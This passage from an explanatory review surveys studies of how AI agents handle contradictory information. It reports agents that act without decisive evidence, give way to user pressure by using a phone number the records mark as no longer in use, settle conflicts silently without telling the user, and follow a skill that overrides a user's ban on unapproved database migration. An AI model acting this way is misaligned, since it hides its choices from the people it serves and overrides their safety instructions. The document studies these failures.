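A missing fact had a very different effect from a contradictory one. When Sadowski and Chudziak removed a figure such as Alice's income, the four accurate models almost never returned the original answer. This is plausibly because the calculation needs an income but can proceed with either filing status. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for agents that use tools. They sometimes kept acting after the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, and they responded more to a conflicting claim from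 the person making the request than to the missing evidence. The results may differ because an agent can send a payment or delete a file without the evidence that would justify it.

### Why this is not explosion

A classical theorem prover with contradictory premises can prove that the tax bill is any amount. The language models mostly gave the amount that one half of the text supports, as if the other half were absent. Similarly, the delivery robot that works backwards from its goal finds beliefs 1, 2 and 7 and drives at the door without ever considering the night lock.

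This makes the error harder to catch from outside and also limits how much a paraconsistent logic could help. A proof that the battery is flat is obviously suspect when the gauge reads full, but a tax bill of $6,621 looks fine. A paraconsistent logic could contribute less here because these models needed to compare two sentences and weren't drawing unrelated conclusions.

Explosion can still occur if the agent passes its premises to a prover, where it can help reveal that the premises are inconsistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small language model trained to work with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of sentences can all be true together. In one transcript, Z3 found a contradiction when the model added a claim to the premises, and again when it added the claim's denial instead. The model then tested the premises alone and correctly concluded that they were inconsistent. This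 check is close to the test for vacuous proofs, and it takes almost no extra work for an agent that tries both a claim and its denial. In a second transcript, the contradiction came from assumptions that the model had added to the problem. The two transcripts don't show how reliably the model finds such contradictions.

### Changing the action

An agent can notice a contradiction and still act as if it hadn't. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, gave GPT-4o premises such as "if A then B", "A" and "not B". In its written reasoning, the model often pointed out the inconsistency but still concluded B, arguing that A is true and implies B.

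GPT-4o got 56 per cent of the questions about contradictory premises right, but that figure depends on the researchers' convention that the correct answer to every such question is "False", so the model's written reasoning shows more about whether it noticed the contradictions. Bao and colleagues also trained small models to check the premises before deducing anything. These models correctly answered every test question with contradictory premises, but the questions came from the same template as the training examples.

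*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose mistakes had simulated consequences. Nine models each attempted 238 tasks in which they talked to a simulated user and called tools. To succeed, an agent had to detect the conflict and avoid exposing or changing protected data. The table gives success rates after people checked the results.

| What conflicts | Tasks | Best model | Worst model |
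|---|---|---|---|
| The user's claim and general knowledge | 71 | MiniMax-M3, 68% | Gemini 3 Flash, 7% |
| The user's name and the customer record | 93 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 73% | gpt-oss-120b, 12% |
| An outdated record and a current one | 74 | Gemini 3 Flash, 80% | gpt-oss-120b, 23% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best of all the models on one kind of conflict and worst on another, so handling contradictions does not seem to be a single skill.

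In one task from the first group, the user asked for the import tariff on sushi based on its country of origin, which the user said was Korea. Most of the agents calculated the tariff for Korea, although their instructions were to correct false premises before using a tool. On tasks about the origin of foods, eight of the nine models failed every time. The sushi case is a little artificial, since real tariffs depend on where the goods were made, not where the dish was invented. But the models also did badly on the birthplaces of historical figures, where the best model succeeded in 7 of 27 tasks.

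The agents began to reason correctly when the simulated user sounded less sure, which suggests that they had the right fact available even when they failed. Pressure from the user could also reverse a correct decision. In one task, the records marked a phone number as no longer in use, and some models, including GPT-5.1, recognised this but used the number after the user insisted. Lyu and colleagues recommend building identity and permission checks into the tools themselves, so that private records stay protected even if the model misses a conflict.

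### Choosing a side without mentioning it

In KC-Bench, one side of each conflict was wrong. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) covers conflicts in which neither side had priority, between an agent's stored memory of its user and a "skill", a set of instructions written by a developer. In one of the 52 scenarios, the memory named an old server for deploying software and the skill named a new one. The user then simply asked the agent to start the deployment.

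In 89 per cent of the 1,383 runs completed by three open-weight models, the agent disclosed nothing about the conflict. When an agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, it almost always produced only the tool call, so the user had no chance to object.

The order of the texts affected which one a model followed, just as the order of the robot's rules affected the result of a program that stops at the first answer. For conflicts about facts and procedures, all three models followed the skill more often when it was closer to the user's request. This pattern did not hold for conflicts about the format of an answer.

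Pandey also tried adding a rule that the skill always takes precedence, which is a simple ranking of beliefs. The rule made the two stronger models follow the skill more often overall. In some scenarios, however, the skill required an action that the user's memory prohibited, such as migrating a database without approval. One of the two models, GPT-OSS-20B, followed the skill in 28 per cent of these runs without the rule and 90 per cent with it. A designer who wrote such a rule to settle conflicts about server names could unintentionally override a user's safety instructions.

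### Conflicts that the agent cannot resolve

Sometimes the agent lacks the information to resolve the conflict, and the right response is to ask, give conditional advice or suggest something reversible. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, TANGLE, contains 541 such cases. In one, a user wants to know which documents to gather for an insurance claim. A written policy and a verbal exception give different filing rules, and nothing on record shows whether the exception is valid. A good answer would advise the user to keep all the evidence and get the exception confirmed in writing.

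The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o, this time giving them the complete notes so that no memory system could lose the conflicting information. Two other language models marked each response out of 20, with up to 4 points each for recognising the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking useful questions and staying faithful to the notes. No model's average reached 15. All were better at recognising a conflict than at deciding what to do about it, and all scored lowest on asking questions.

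The gap was widest when the notes described a habit that kept changing, such as a sleep schedule the user had adopted and abandoned several times. The models recounted this history accurately, averaging about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but then recommended a fixed routine as though the latest change would last. They averaged only about 0.7 for asking questions.

Yang and colleagues had models choose a type of response, such as "clarify", "verify" or "reversible trial", before writing the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 improved, most of all on changing habits and conflicting sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its advice to the evidence better but covered less of what mattered, so its total score stayed about the same.

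### How the newest models do

Many of the worst results come from small or old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the sixteen models tested on the logic puzzles included none of the leading commercial systems. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested much stronger models.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports were out of date or contradicted one another. For example, a helper agent relying on old stored data reports that a new software version is working and urges the main agent to send customers to it. The live dashboard shows that the new version is failing, so the main agent should go back to the previous one. This is the same fault as the outdated plane count in TacAir-Soar, except that here the outdated belief belongs to another agent.

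The instructions alerted the agents to each contradiction, so the test mainly measures how they handled it. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 28.7 per cent of the tasks and meeting 66.8 per cent of the individual requirements on average. Claude Opus 5 completed about 25 per cent of the tasks. The stronger models generally checked the screen to find out who was right, while weaker ones followed the misleading report.

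The completion rates may understate how well the models handle contradictions. An agent failed a task if it missed a single requirement, so it could resolve the conflict correctly and still fail by missing a closing step, such as releasing a shared file or handing the work over. Even the best models failed more than 58 per cent of these steps. The completion rates are still poor for agents that knew about the conflict from the start.

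*Era by Eon* (2026) tests models on business questions whose answers are scattered across company records. For one question, the records contained conflicting amounts. Claude Fable 5.1 answered it correctly in all six runs, while the other models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered it correctly in only one of their 30 combined runs. Six runs on a single question are limited evidence, but Claude Fable 5.1 had to find the conflicting amounts and choose the right one to answer correctly.
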